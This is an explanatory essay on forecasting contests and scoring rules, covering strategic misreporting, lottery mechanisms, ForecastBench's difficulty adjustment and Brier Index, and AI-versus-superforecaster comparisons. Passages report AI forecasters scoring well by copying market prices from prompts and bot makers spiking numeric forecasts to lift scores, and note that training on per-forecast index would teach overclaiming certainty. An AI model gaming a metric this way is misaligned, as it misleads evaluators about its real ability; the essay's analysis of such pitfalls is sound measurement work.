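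Real contestants do misreport their probabilities to improve their chance of a prize. In 2017 Kaggle ran a contest to forecast the probability of each team beating each other team in the US college basketball championship. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, won against more than 400 others. He told Kaggle in an interview that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which carried a prize. According to an extract from the interview in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he simulated the tournament and the rival submissions 10,000 times. He estimated that he had a 15% chance of a top-five finish if he submitted his actual probabilities and a 25% chance with the optimised submission. The optimised submission had two entries, so some of that gain may have come from the second entry rather than from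 misreporting.

Witkowski and colleagues see two problems for the organisers. The organisers don't get the forecaster's real probabilities, and the forecaster spends time studying rivals instead of the games.

A contestant who is well ahead has the opposite incentive. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) recalls leading his mathematics department's World Cup contest with a few games to go. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. They turned out to nearly match the bookmakers' probabilities, which the colleague in second place had been submitting all along.

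Such tricks can still work in a contest with many questions, contrary to what was commonly assumed. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved this for the case where one forecaster knows the true chances and everyone else knows nothing. For example, suppose ten events each have a true chance of 0.9, and the informed forecaster has one rival, who always says 0.5. To beat him, she needs at least eight of the events to happen if she says 0.9, but only at least seven if she says 0.7. Hedging to 0.7 raises her chance of winning from 96% to 99%, counting a tie as half a win, but worsens her expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13.

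The theorem holds for any number of events, but the gain quickly becomes tiny as the number grows. With 32 events, the honest forecaster in this example wins more than 99.9% of the time.

Monroe and colleagues also show that two well-matched contestants will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's reports. The researchers expect exaggeration to return with more than two good contestants, because each has to beat the best of the rest. They conjecture that the best forecaster would still usually win a long enough contest, so the contest could measure skill even if it didn't encourage honest reports.

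### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, meaning one where the reports and outcomes determine the winner without a random draw, is strictly incentive compatible. With a single event and the other contestants' reports fixed, each report a forecaster could make either always wins, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. There are infinitely many probabilities but only these four patterns, so at least two probabilities must share a pattern. If she believes one of them, she does just as well by reporting the other. The same argument holds with more events, because the number of patterns grows but stays finite.

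This rules out only strict incentives for honesty. A contest that gave the prize to the oldest contestant would give people no reason either to lie or to be honest.

Their first solution is the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. For one event and n contestants, it works as follows:

1. Score every contestant with a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. One minus the Brier score will do.
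2. Give each contestant a starting chance of 1/n.
3. Adjust that chance by 1/n times the difference between her score and the average score of the others.
4. Draw the winner at random using these chances.

The adjustments add up to zero, so the chances add up to 1. A contestant can't affect the others' scores, so she can improve her chance only by improving her own expected score. Under a proper rule, that means reporting her belief. Dividing each score by the total score would also give chances that add up to 1, but forecasters would then gain by shifting their reports towards the less likely outcome, because the total depends on the outcome.

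Suppose 0.8 is correct in the earlier example, where one forecaster believes 0.8 and the other 0.9. Under ELF, the first forecaster's chance of the prize is 0.485 if the event happens and 0.585 if it doesn't, which averages 0.505. If she exaggerates to 1, her average chance falls to 0.485. She does better by reporting honestly, but her chance of beating the less accurate forecaster is only slightly above one half.

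ELF always gives a more accurate forecaster a higher chance of winning than a less accurate one. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no strictly incentive-compatible contest with this property can favour the better forecaster more strongly. With several events, ELF averages each contestant's chances across them. In a contest with n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, however many events there are, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time.

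They also show that, under similar conditions, no strictly incentive-compatible contest can always give forecasters with better scores a better chance of winning if the score is unbounded. This rules out the log score, which Winkler had thought was the only score suited to both eliciting honest reports and evaluating forecasters.

Their second mechanism, I-ELF (I for "independent"), runs a separate ELF lottery for each event. The winner of each lottery gets a point, and whoever has the most points wins the prize. A more accurate forecaster is more likely to win each point, so as the number of independent events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins the prize approaches 1.

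I-ELF is strictly incentive compatible only if contestants treat the events as unrelated, so that news about one wouldn't change their beliefs about another. Suppose two questions depend on the same election. A point on the second question might decide the contest only if the first had a particular outcome. A forecaster would then want to report what she would believe about the second question given that outcome, which may differ from what she believes now.

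I-ELF also needs a lot of events. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster competing against n − 1 others who are certain of the wrong answer every time. She has a 2/n chance of winning each point, while each of the others has a chance of slightly under 1/n. With 100 contestants and 100 events, her expected score is two points, and at least one of her 99 rivals will almost certainly have three or more.

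They prove that with n contestants, the number of events I-ELF needs grows in proportion to n log n, while a top-score contest among honest forecasters needs a number that grows only with log n. With 100 contestants, their formulas guarantee a 95% chance of choosing someone whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best after about 1,500 events for the honest top-score contest and about 440,000 for I-ELF. These are upper bounds, so fewer events may be enough. But a margin of 0.1 is generous, since someone who was off by 0.3 on every question would still qualify.

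Frongillo and colleagues propose a compromise from machine learning. The organisers still draw the winner at random, but each contestant's chance of winning changes only gradually as total scores change. Contestants then do best by reporting something close to their beliefs, and the number of events needed again grows only with log n. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) knew of no meaningful competition that had used either this method or the lotteries, and they think one important reason is that both rely on chance to pick the winner.

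### Rules on forecasting platforms

Even without a prize, a contest can give forecasters bad incentives if its score is improper. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found such a score on Good Judgment Open, a public site from which the company Good Judgment recruits superforecasters, and on other sites that used the same software. Forecasters there can update their probabilities while a question is open, and the site averages their Brier scores over that time. This average is improper when a question can close early because the event has happened.

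Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0 after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole life of the question, and her score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of its life, and her score is (2/52)p². Her expected score is

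0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p².

This is lowest when p is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or 74%. So a forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting 74%.

In general, if she believes t and the early period is a fraction w of the full length, her best report is t/(t + (1 − t)w). For a 1% chance that something happens on the first day of a two-year question, that gives 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86% for this case, because they put 1 into the formula in place of 0.01.)

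They fix this by weighting each day by the question's planned length, regardless of when it closes. The first two weeks then count for 2/52 in both cases, and the best report is again 10%.

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) describes a similar flaw that arises even with a proper rule. Suppose a forecaster gets paid as soon as the outcome is known, and she values early payments more than late ones. If one outcome would become known sooner than the other, she in effect multiplies her score by a different factor for each outcome, which makes the rule improper. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on one of the sites, CSET-Foretell, who noticed something similar. Under a question about antitrust suits, the forecaster wrote that a "yes" would bring many points, while a "no" could only come years later, when those points would no longer matter.

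Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flawed score. It had raised the problem with the sponsor, the US intelligence research agency IARPA, during the original tournament, but the other participants voted against fixing it. The company's in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper rule, but the flawed score had helped to decide who became a superforecaster. Sempere and Lawsen also suspect that the flawed score made "extremizing", or pushing a group's average forecast towards 0 or 1, look better than it was, though they guess that this effect was small.

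They had different complaints about Metaculus, another large forecasting site. Its points rewarded people for answering many questions. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster there, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by copying the community's median forecast. Cash prizes for the top few places also discouraged people from sharing what they knew, and one top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less for that reason.

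In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its points with a Baseline score, which compares a forecaster with chance, and a Peer score, which compares her with other forecasters. Both are based on the log score, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Metaculus now also divides tournament prizes according to forecasters' total Peer scores. In *introducing simpler fairer tournament scores*, it says it expects far fewer cases of the top forecaster taking more than 90% of the money.

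This should weaken the incentive to gamble but doesn't remove it. A forecaster's share of a fixed pot still depends on everyone else's totals, much as in the division that Witkowski and colleagues warn against. Her share can't fall below zero, so she has little to lose if she is far behind. Metaculus also gives medals to the top performers in each tournament, and Sempere and Lawsen point out that reputation can matter more to forecasters than money.

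The totals also depend on how many questions a person forecasts, not just on skill. In Metaculus's example, a forecaster who averages +40 on 30 questions has a total of 1,200, while an equally good one who joined halfway through has 600. Ranking by total sensibly rewards people for forecasting more, but it would mislead someone who read it as a list of the most accurate forecasters.

### How often luck beats skill

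Now suppose everyone is honest and answers every question. The true chance is always 0.5, A says 0.5 each time, and B says 0.6. A's Brier score is 0.25 on every question. B's score is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, which averages 0.26. B is therefore worse by 0.01 on average, but on any one question B is either 0.09 better or 0.11 worse, so the standard deviation of the gap is 0.1.

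The standard error of the average gap is 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of questions. It is 0.01 after 100 questions and 0.005 after 400, so it takes 400 questions for the expected gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. After 100 questions, B is ahead if at least 56 of the events have happened, which has a chance of about 14%. After 400, B's chance of being ahead is about 2%. (MacKay works through the same case and gets 16% for 100 questions, because he uses the normal curve as an approximation.)

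More generally, if A always reports the true chance p and B is always off by d, the expected gap reaches two standard errors after 16p(1 − p)/d² questions. That is 1,600 questions if B is off by 0.05 and the true chance is 0.5, and 76 if B is off by 0.1 and the true chance is 0.05. Even after that many questions, the observed gap will fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because it is as likely to be below its expected value as above it.

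Few contests are long enough. The Metaculus Cup runs for four months, with an average of about four new questions a week, or roughly 70 in total. The same arithmetic applies to leaderboards for AI forecasters.

A is less likely to win against a larger field. Suppose A faces 20 rivals who say 0.4 or 0.6 at random on each question. Each has the same 14% chance of beating A over 100 questions, so the chance that none of them beats A is only about 5%.

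In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest with more varied questions and contestants. The 100 questions had true chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with ten questions at each value. The 300 contestants had typical errors that rose in even steps from 0 for the best to 0.3 for the worst. On each question, a contestant reported the true chance plus or minus their own error, with the sign chosen at random, and the lowest total of squared errors won.

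The scores worked well for comparing two people. A contestant whose error was 0.05 smaller than the other's won about 75% of the time, and one whose error was 0.1 smaller won about 90% of the time. But in the full field of 300, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

The best contestants all give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score, as if only one of them had entered. A perfect forecaster expects a total score of 16.75, where lower is better, and someone with an error of 0.1 expects about 17.75. But many contestants have errors of about that size, and they err in different directions on different questions. By luck, a few of them lean towards what happened on most questions, and one of those few usually wins.

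The most extreme version of this result occurs only when some contestants are almost perfect. When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 0.15 and 0.45, more accurate contestants became more likely to win, though the very best still won less often than he would have guessed. He also warns that his contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters rely on much the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. If everyone overestimated the chances, for instance, the best forecaster would win fairly often.

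van der Eng (2025), in *Analysis of the Prediction Tournament Paradox*, tried other scoring rules. The log score was among those that did best, but no rule removed the paradox. It was worse when the true chances were near 0.5, as the formula above would suggest.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a ten-question contest that combined exaggeration and luck, and counted how often each type of forecaster reached the top five. Skilled forecasters who took their answer closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random got there most often. Unskilled forecasters came next, followed by skilled forecasters who exaggerated all their answers slightly, and then skilled forecasters who answered honestly.

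There is still evidence of forecasting skill. Aldous quotes research on the Good Judgment Project which found that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions for two further years. This is much better evidence than winning one contest, because luck in one year doesn't carry over to the next.

### Testing whether the winner is better

MacKay gives a test for comparing two forecasters without knowing the true chances. If their probabilities typically differ by d, then over N questions the difference between their average Brier scores has a standard deviation due to luck of at most d/√N. If d is 0.1, that is 0.01 over 100 questions, so a gap of more than 0.02 is hard to explain by luck. MacKay suggests as a rule of thumb that someone who wins by more than that is almost certainly the best forecaster.

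The threshold depends on how different the forecasts are. A gambler whose probabilities typically differ from the runner-up's by 0.3 would need a margin of 0.06. But a large gap proves little if someone compares the winner of a field of 300 with a mid-ranked contestant, because they chose the winner for having an extreme score.

MacKay applied a version of the test to the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup contest, which he had won by 0.002. He concluded that he had probably been lucky, and that he could rank the leading players only to within about three to five places.

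Srinivasan and colleagues try to get more information from the same number of questions. To score a forecaster, their method, WOMAC ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), uses the outcomes to find which of the other contestants were most accurate, averages their forecasts, and takes her squared distance from that average instead of from the outcome. Suppose an event with a true chance of 0.05 happens. A forecaster who said 0.06 gets a very poor Brier score, but if the best of the others averaged 0.04, she does very well under WOMAC.

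They tested this on two sets of real forecasts. One came from 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the other from 304 people who answered most of 58 questions in an IARPA programme. For each set, they repeatedly scored people on some of the questions and checked how well those scores predicted their Brier scores on ten others. WOMAC scores on the first group of questions predicted Brier scores on the other ten better than Brier scores on the first group did.

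Srinivasan and colleagues haven't proved that honest reporting is the best strategy under WOMAC. They prove that, under certain conditions, a contest scored against the true chances would give each contestant no reason to lie if the others were honest, and they argue that scoring against a good average of forecasts comes close to this. But a forecaster who believes 0.9 because of something only she knows, and who thinks her best rivals' forecasts will average 0.6, expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 0.9 and none for reporting 0.6. The researchers think such second-guessing is unlikely to be a problem, because the outcomes determine whose forecasts go into the average. They acknowledge that past forecasts can't settle this, because the people who made them weren't trying to win under WOMAC.

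## ForecastBench and forecasters who answered different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public test of how well AI systems predict real events, and compares the systems with superforecasters. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, but new AI systems keep joining. A system that joins today answers none of the questions the superforecasters answered.

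Every two weeks the institute sets 500 yes-or-no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorized the answers. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes two kinds of question. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from templates and public data series. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later, and another was whether the Philippines would have more riots than its recent average. The other half are *market questions*, which come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. One of these was whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two kinds count equally towards a forecaster's overall score.

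At first the institute ranked everyone by plain Brier score. This works when everyone answers the same questions, as they did in 2024. When they answer different questions, a forecaster can score better just by facing more predictable events, like the forecaster in the desert who overstates the chance of rain. The institute therefore switched to a *difficulty-adjusted Brier score* in October 2025.

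### Adjusting for difficulty

For a market question, the market's own error serves as the measure of difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, sets out the calculation from ForecastBench's published code:

1. Take the forecaster's Brier score on the question.
2. Subtract the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.
3. Average the results over all the forecaster's market questions.
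4. Add a constant C, the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, so that the result looks like an ordinary Brier score again.

Here is an invented example with two forecasters who answered different questions:

| Forecaster | Market price | Report | Outcome | Forecaster's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 0.2 | No | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
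| Ana | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.3 | No | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |

Ana's plain Brier score is much better than Ben's, averaging 0.04 against his 0.125. But she answered two easy questions and scored 0.03 worse than the market on average, while Ben answered two hard ones and scored 0.08 better. Adding these differences (+0.03 and −0.08) to the market's average score over all four questions, 0.1075, gives Ana 0.1375 and Ben 0.0275.

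If p is the true chance of an event, q the report and m the market price, the forecaster's expected score and the market's both contain p(1 − p), the unpredictability of the event, so it cancels:

**expected difference = (q − p)² − (m − p)²**

The rule stays proper, because a forecaster's report doesn't change the market's score. But the market's error, (m − p)², is still in the formula, so a forecaster gains from answering questions on which the market was badly wrong.

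Dataset questions have no market price. For these, the institute estimates difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered, using a *two-way fixed effects* model. The model treats each score as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and it picks the numbers that fit all the scores best. Suppose the average Brier scores in two rounds are:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
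| Superforecasters | 0.10 | |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Newer model | | 0.17 |

The older model answered both rounds and scored 0.06 worse in the second, so the second round counts as 0.06 harder. Subtracting that from the newer model's 0.17 gives 0.11, slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.10.

This comparison depends entirely on the older model. If it did worse in the second round because its knowledge was out of date, the questions seem harder than they were and the newer model seems better than it is. The institute therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training cutoff. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that even GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the two are compared indirectly, using other models' results.

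Both methods also subtract the same amount from everyone who answered a question, although a hard question doesn't affect everyone equally. Someone who always says 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 however hard the question is. She would average 0.24 worse than the market on Ana's questions but only 0.045 worse on Ben's. Dominus found a milder version of this in the real data. When the market's squared error rises, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds as much, so most forecasters look better relative to the market on hard questions. The effect happens to be tiny for the superforecasters. They beat the market by 0.0173 on average, and correcting for their mix of questions would make that 0.0179.

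Even with these flaws, the adjustment is much better than using plain Brier scores. Dominus reports that in the institute's own simulations, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

### Rare events and coin flips

The Brier score can also give a surprising ranking when everyone answers the same questions. Someone who knows only an event's chance, and reports it, expects a score of 0.25 on a coin flip but 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance. Even knowing in advance whether the rarer event will happen would therefore improve the expected score by only 0.0475.

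Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example with 50 questions of each type:

| Forecaster | 50 rare events | 50 coin flips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on rare events, no skill on coin flips | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| No skill on rare events, some skill on coin flips | 0.0475 | 0.15 | about 0.1 |

The second forecaster wins, although the first knew exactly which rare events would happen. The difficulty adjustment can't change this, because it subtracts the same amounts from both.

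The second forecaster is better than the table may suggest. To get from 0.25 to 0.15, she could sort questions that look evenly balanced into events with an 82% chance and events with an 18% chance, which takes a lot of knowledge. Under log loss she would still win, but only narrowly, with a score of 0.338 against 0.347. Whether she should win depends on what the forecasts are for. For example, an insurer that wants to know which two or three of 50 possible disasters will happen should hire the first forecaster.

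The problem matters for ForecastBench because, according to Dominus, about half of its market questions are priced within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, since each weights the various kinds of skill differently.

### The Brier Index

A Brier score of 0.086 means little to most readers, because it is in units of squared probability and lower is better. In March 2026 the institute began to publish a *Brier Index* instead:

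**Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%**

On the index, perfect foresight gets 100%, always saying 0.5 gets 50%, and being certain and wrong every time gets 0%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, where the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 became 70.6% and the best AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9%. An index of 70.6% is what someone would get by giving a probability of 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't. It isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster got right.

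Kučinskas and colleagues originally wrote that the index was strictly proper because it is a monotonic transformation of the Brier score, meaning that a better Brier score always gives a better index. A reader questioned this in the comments, citing the case of a single question. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed, and on 5 March it published a correction that thanks Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti for pointing out the error.

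For one question with forecast f and outcome o, the square root undoes the squaring, so the index is 100(1 − |f − o|). This is again the unsquared gap between report and outcome, with the scale reversed. Someone who believes the chance is 0.7 therefore expects a score of 58 if she reports 0.7 and 70 if she reports 1.

Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change which report is best. Neither does flipping the sign so that higher scores are better. Taking a square root can change the best report, because the expected value of a square root isn't the square root of the expected value. The size of the change depends on how much the average score varies by chance before the root is taken. If a forecaster believes that two independent questions each have a 0.7 probability of resolving yes, she gets the best expected index by reporting 1 on both.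 With ten such questions, her best report falls to about 0.72. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions on many subjects, so forecasters have very little incentive to exaggerate.

The ranking doesn't depend on that argument, because the institute averages the Brier scores first and takes the square root afterwards. Whoever has the lower average Brier score must then have the higher index. If it had instead calculated an index for each question and averaged those, the order could have changed. Suppose two forecasters answer a long series of questions on events that happen 70% of the time:

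| Report on every question | Average Brier score | Index of the average | Average of the single-question indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 54.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 45.2% | 70% |

The index is therefore safe to use on the leaderboard, but paying a forecaster or training a model by the index on each separate forecast would teach them to claim certainty.

The index keeps the order of forecasters but changes the distances between their scores. The institute had drawn a straight line through the best AI scores over time to estimate when AI would match the superforecasters. The estimate was March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the index, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence that either line was more reliable.

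### What copying the market scores

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any language model on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that it scored so well because it mostly repeated market prices it was given. On the main leaderboard, called Tournament, the prompt for a market question could include the market's price from about ten days before forecasts were due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

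This is honest. A forecaster with no other information should believe the market, and a proper rule encourages her to report that belief. The forecast will usually be accurate too, so it deserves a good Brier score. But readers would be wrong to take that score as evidence that the model can work out probabilities for itself. Paleka and colleagues suggested that benchmarks openly give models the crowd's forecast and measure how much the models improve on it.

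Dominus points out that ForecastBench's adjustment for market questions already does nearly that. Copying the market price on the due date gives a difference of exactly zero, so a forecaster's adjusted score shows what she added to the market. The institute doesn't mark this zero point on its leaderboard. Dominus calculated where it was in August 2026, along with the score for copying the older price in the prompt:

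| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Best AI system (Cassi AI) | 76.6% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6% |
| Anyone copying the price on the due date | 72.3% |
| Anyone copying the older price in the prompt | 70.9% |
| The institute's baseline models, with the price | 68.1% |
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5% |

The baseline models barely beat a forecaster who always answers 0.5 when they weren't given a market price. Even when they were given one, they scored worse than they would have by submitting that price as their forecast.

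Copying the price in the prompt scores 70.9%, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better. Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts for statistical significance and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after he corrected for the number of tests. He compared the forecasts with the market price on the due date, although the article describes them as losing to the price the forecasters "were handed". The due-date price reflected ten more days of news and had a better Brier score (0.077 compared with 0.084), so the test was harder than the article suggests.

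Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each did better than the market when tested separately, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that testing them separately is fair because others had singled them out for discussion before the analysis.

Dominus acknowledges that a forecast close to the market price isn't proof of copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with the market. The article also says copying couldn't reach the 72.3% line, because no prompt contained the price on the due date. But an AI system with web access could look that price up, which is why the institute uses the due-date price as the reference for systems on the Tournament leaderboard.

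The constant C also makes index values from different dates hard to compare. The superforecasters' forecasts and their margin of 0.0173 over the market are fixed, but their published index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August because C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077. C rose because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market.

Everyone's score on a given date contains the same C, so C doesn't affect the ranking on that date, but it can distort comparisons between dates. The best AI system's index in April was 75.8%, slightly higher than the superforecasters' 75.6% in August. With the same margin relative to the market, that system would have had only about 71.8% in August.

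Percentage comparisons of Brier scores have the same weakness. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* converted the two index values back to Brier scores, 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, and concluded that the AI system's error was about 50% larger. With August's value of C, the same forecasts would have given about 33%. Dominus recommends quoting the margin over the market, which doesn't depend on C.

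### The claim of parity with superforecasters

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to clients, wrote its April article partly in response to premature claims that AI had caught up. Those claims relied on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on it in March, but by mid-April three of them had fallen back below as more questions resolved.

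The Forecasting Research Institute made its own claim on 16 July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considered significant because these questions often require judgment about one-off events.

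For the overall score, the institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, so none of the differences was statistically significant. This doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters were equally accurate, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, too few to rule out a sizeable gap in either direction. The institute listed the overlapping confidence intervals as a caveat and said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

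Good Judgment replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. Its main objection was that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, although earlier research by the Good Judgment Project had found that teams beat individuals. The institute had already listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment thought another round of the same design would only postpone the problem.

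A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results had complained that the comparison was unfair in the other direction. It set a single model against the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median is usually more accurate than any one member. The objection applies less to Cassi, which combines several models. But "superforecaster level" could still mean the level of a typical individual, a median of people working separately, or a team, and ForecastBench tested only the median.

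Good Judgment also objected to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database or climate record can settle these, and they are hardly novel events with scarce data. This is a good reason not to infer too much from the category's name, but it doesn't show that Cassi's forecasts were less accurate.

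Good Judgment's last objection was that nobody had explored whether the top systems were forecasting independently or just combining market prices. The July announcement didn't mention this possibility. Dominus's analysis the following month partly addresses it. Cassi's 76.6% is well above what it would have got by copying either price, so Cassi probably added something to the market prices. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

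Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI system matched the market and, according to its written explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters gave the cut a probability of 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 1 beats a forecast of 0.92 by only 0.006 in Brier score, and one success at 100% is little evidence of how often such certainty is justified.

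The leaderboard changes every night. In the figures for 10 and 11 August 2026, Cassi led the superforecasters by one point on market questions. It had first overtaken them on 29 June. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, citing the institute's July results. He put general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems.

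### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus runs a comparison that needs no adjustment for difficulty, because its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions at about the same time. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of ten bots into another. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' *head-to-head score* is

**100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it)**

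This is the difference between two log scores. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The results below come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each average back into a ratio of probabilities:

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 0.89 |
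| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 0.91 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 0.84 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 0.82 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.99 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 1.00 |

In mid-2025, the bots typically assigned the actual outcome about four fifths of the probability that the professionals did. A year later there was almost no difference. Good Judgment's July 2026 statement that the professionals had won every season "by a large margin" relied on results that Metaculus's later ones have superseded.

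The summer result is a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. In the spring, the two teams answered 99 of the same questions. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been some way behind or slightly ahead. Metaculus's comparison uses far fewer questions than ForecastBench, but it doesn't require estimating how the professionals would have done on questions they never saw.

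Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes two other precautions in the spring contest. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots couldn't copy them. It also chose the ten bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so a bot that had been lucky on those questions had no advantage in the comparison.

The professionals still did better as individuals. In the spring they would have taken nine of the top ten places on a joint leaderboard, and in the summer they took six, including the first four. These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison because, with so many entrants, a few will place too high by luck.

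Bot makers also found a way to raise their scores without forecasting better. Some Metaculus questions have numerical answers, and forecasters submit a curve that spreads probability over a range. For a question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, some bots put all their probability into narrow spikes at the whole numbers. This improved their score by making the curve much higher at the right answer.

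Airbus can't deliver half an aircraft, so those spikes honestly described what the bot makers believed, and the scoring rule correctly rewarded them. But they made the bots look better at predicting aircraft deliveries than they were, especially compared with people who had to draw their curves by hand. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that allows only whole numbers.

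## Grading students who grade each other

A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, but a judgement of how well an essay argues its case can't be checked that way. *Peer prediction* is a way of paying people for reports that nobody can check, by comparing each report with other people's reports on the same thing. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues trace it to a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser. Its uses include labelling images, reviewing restaurants and, more recently, scoring language models. It also suits large online courses, where students mark each other's work and staff need some way to assess how well they do it.

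### Paying for agreement

The simplest mechanism is *output agreement*, which gives a person a score of 1 if her report matches a peer's and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two students each mark the same essays as pass or fail. Both students think that 75% of the essays should pass, and they have the same essays in mind. They also both think that another 5% should fail. They disagree on the remaining 20%, and each student favors passing half of those.

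If both students are honest, their reports match on 80% of essays, so each expects an average score of 0.80 per essay. But each student thinks 15% of the essays should fail, and the other agrees on only a third of those. A student who thinks an essay should fail therefore expects 1/3 if she fails it and 2/3 if she passes it. If she passed every essay unread while the other student stayed honest, she would average 0.85. If both students passed every essay, each would score 1 every time.

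According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025), output agreement needs whatever opinion a person holds to also be the most likely one for her peer. Rare opinions, such as a fail in this class, often break this condition.

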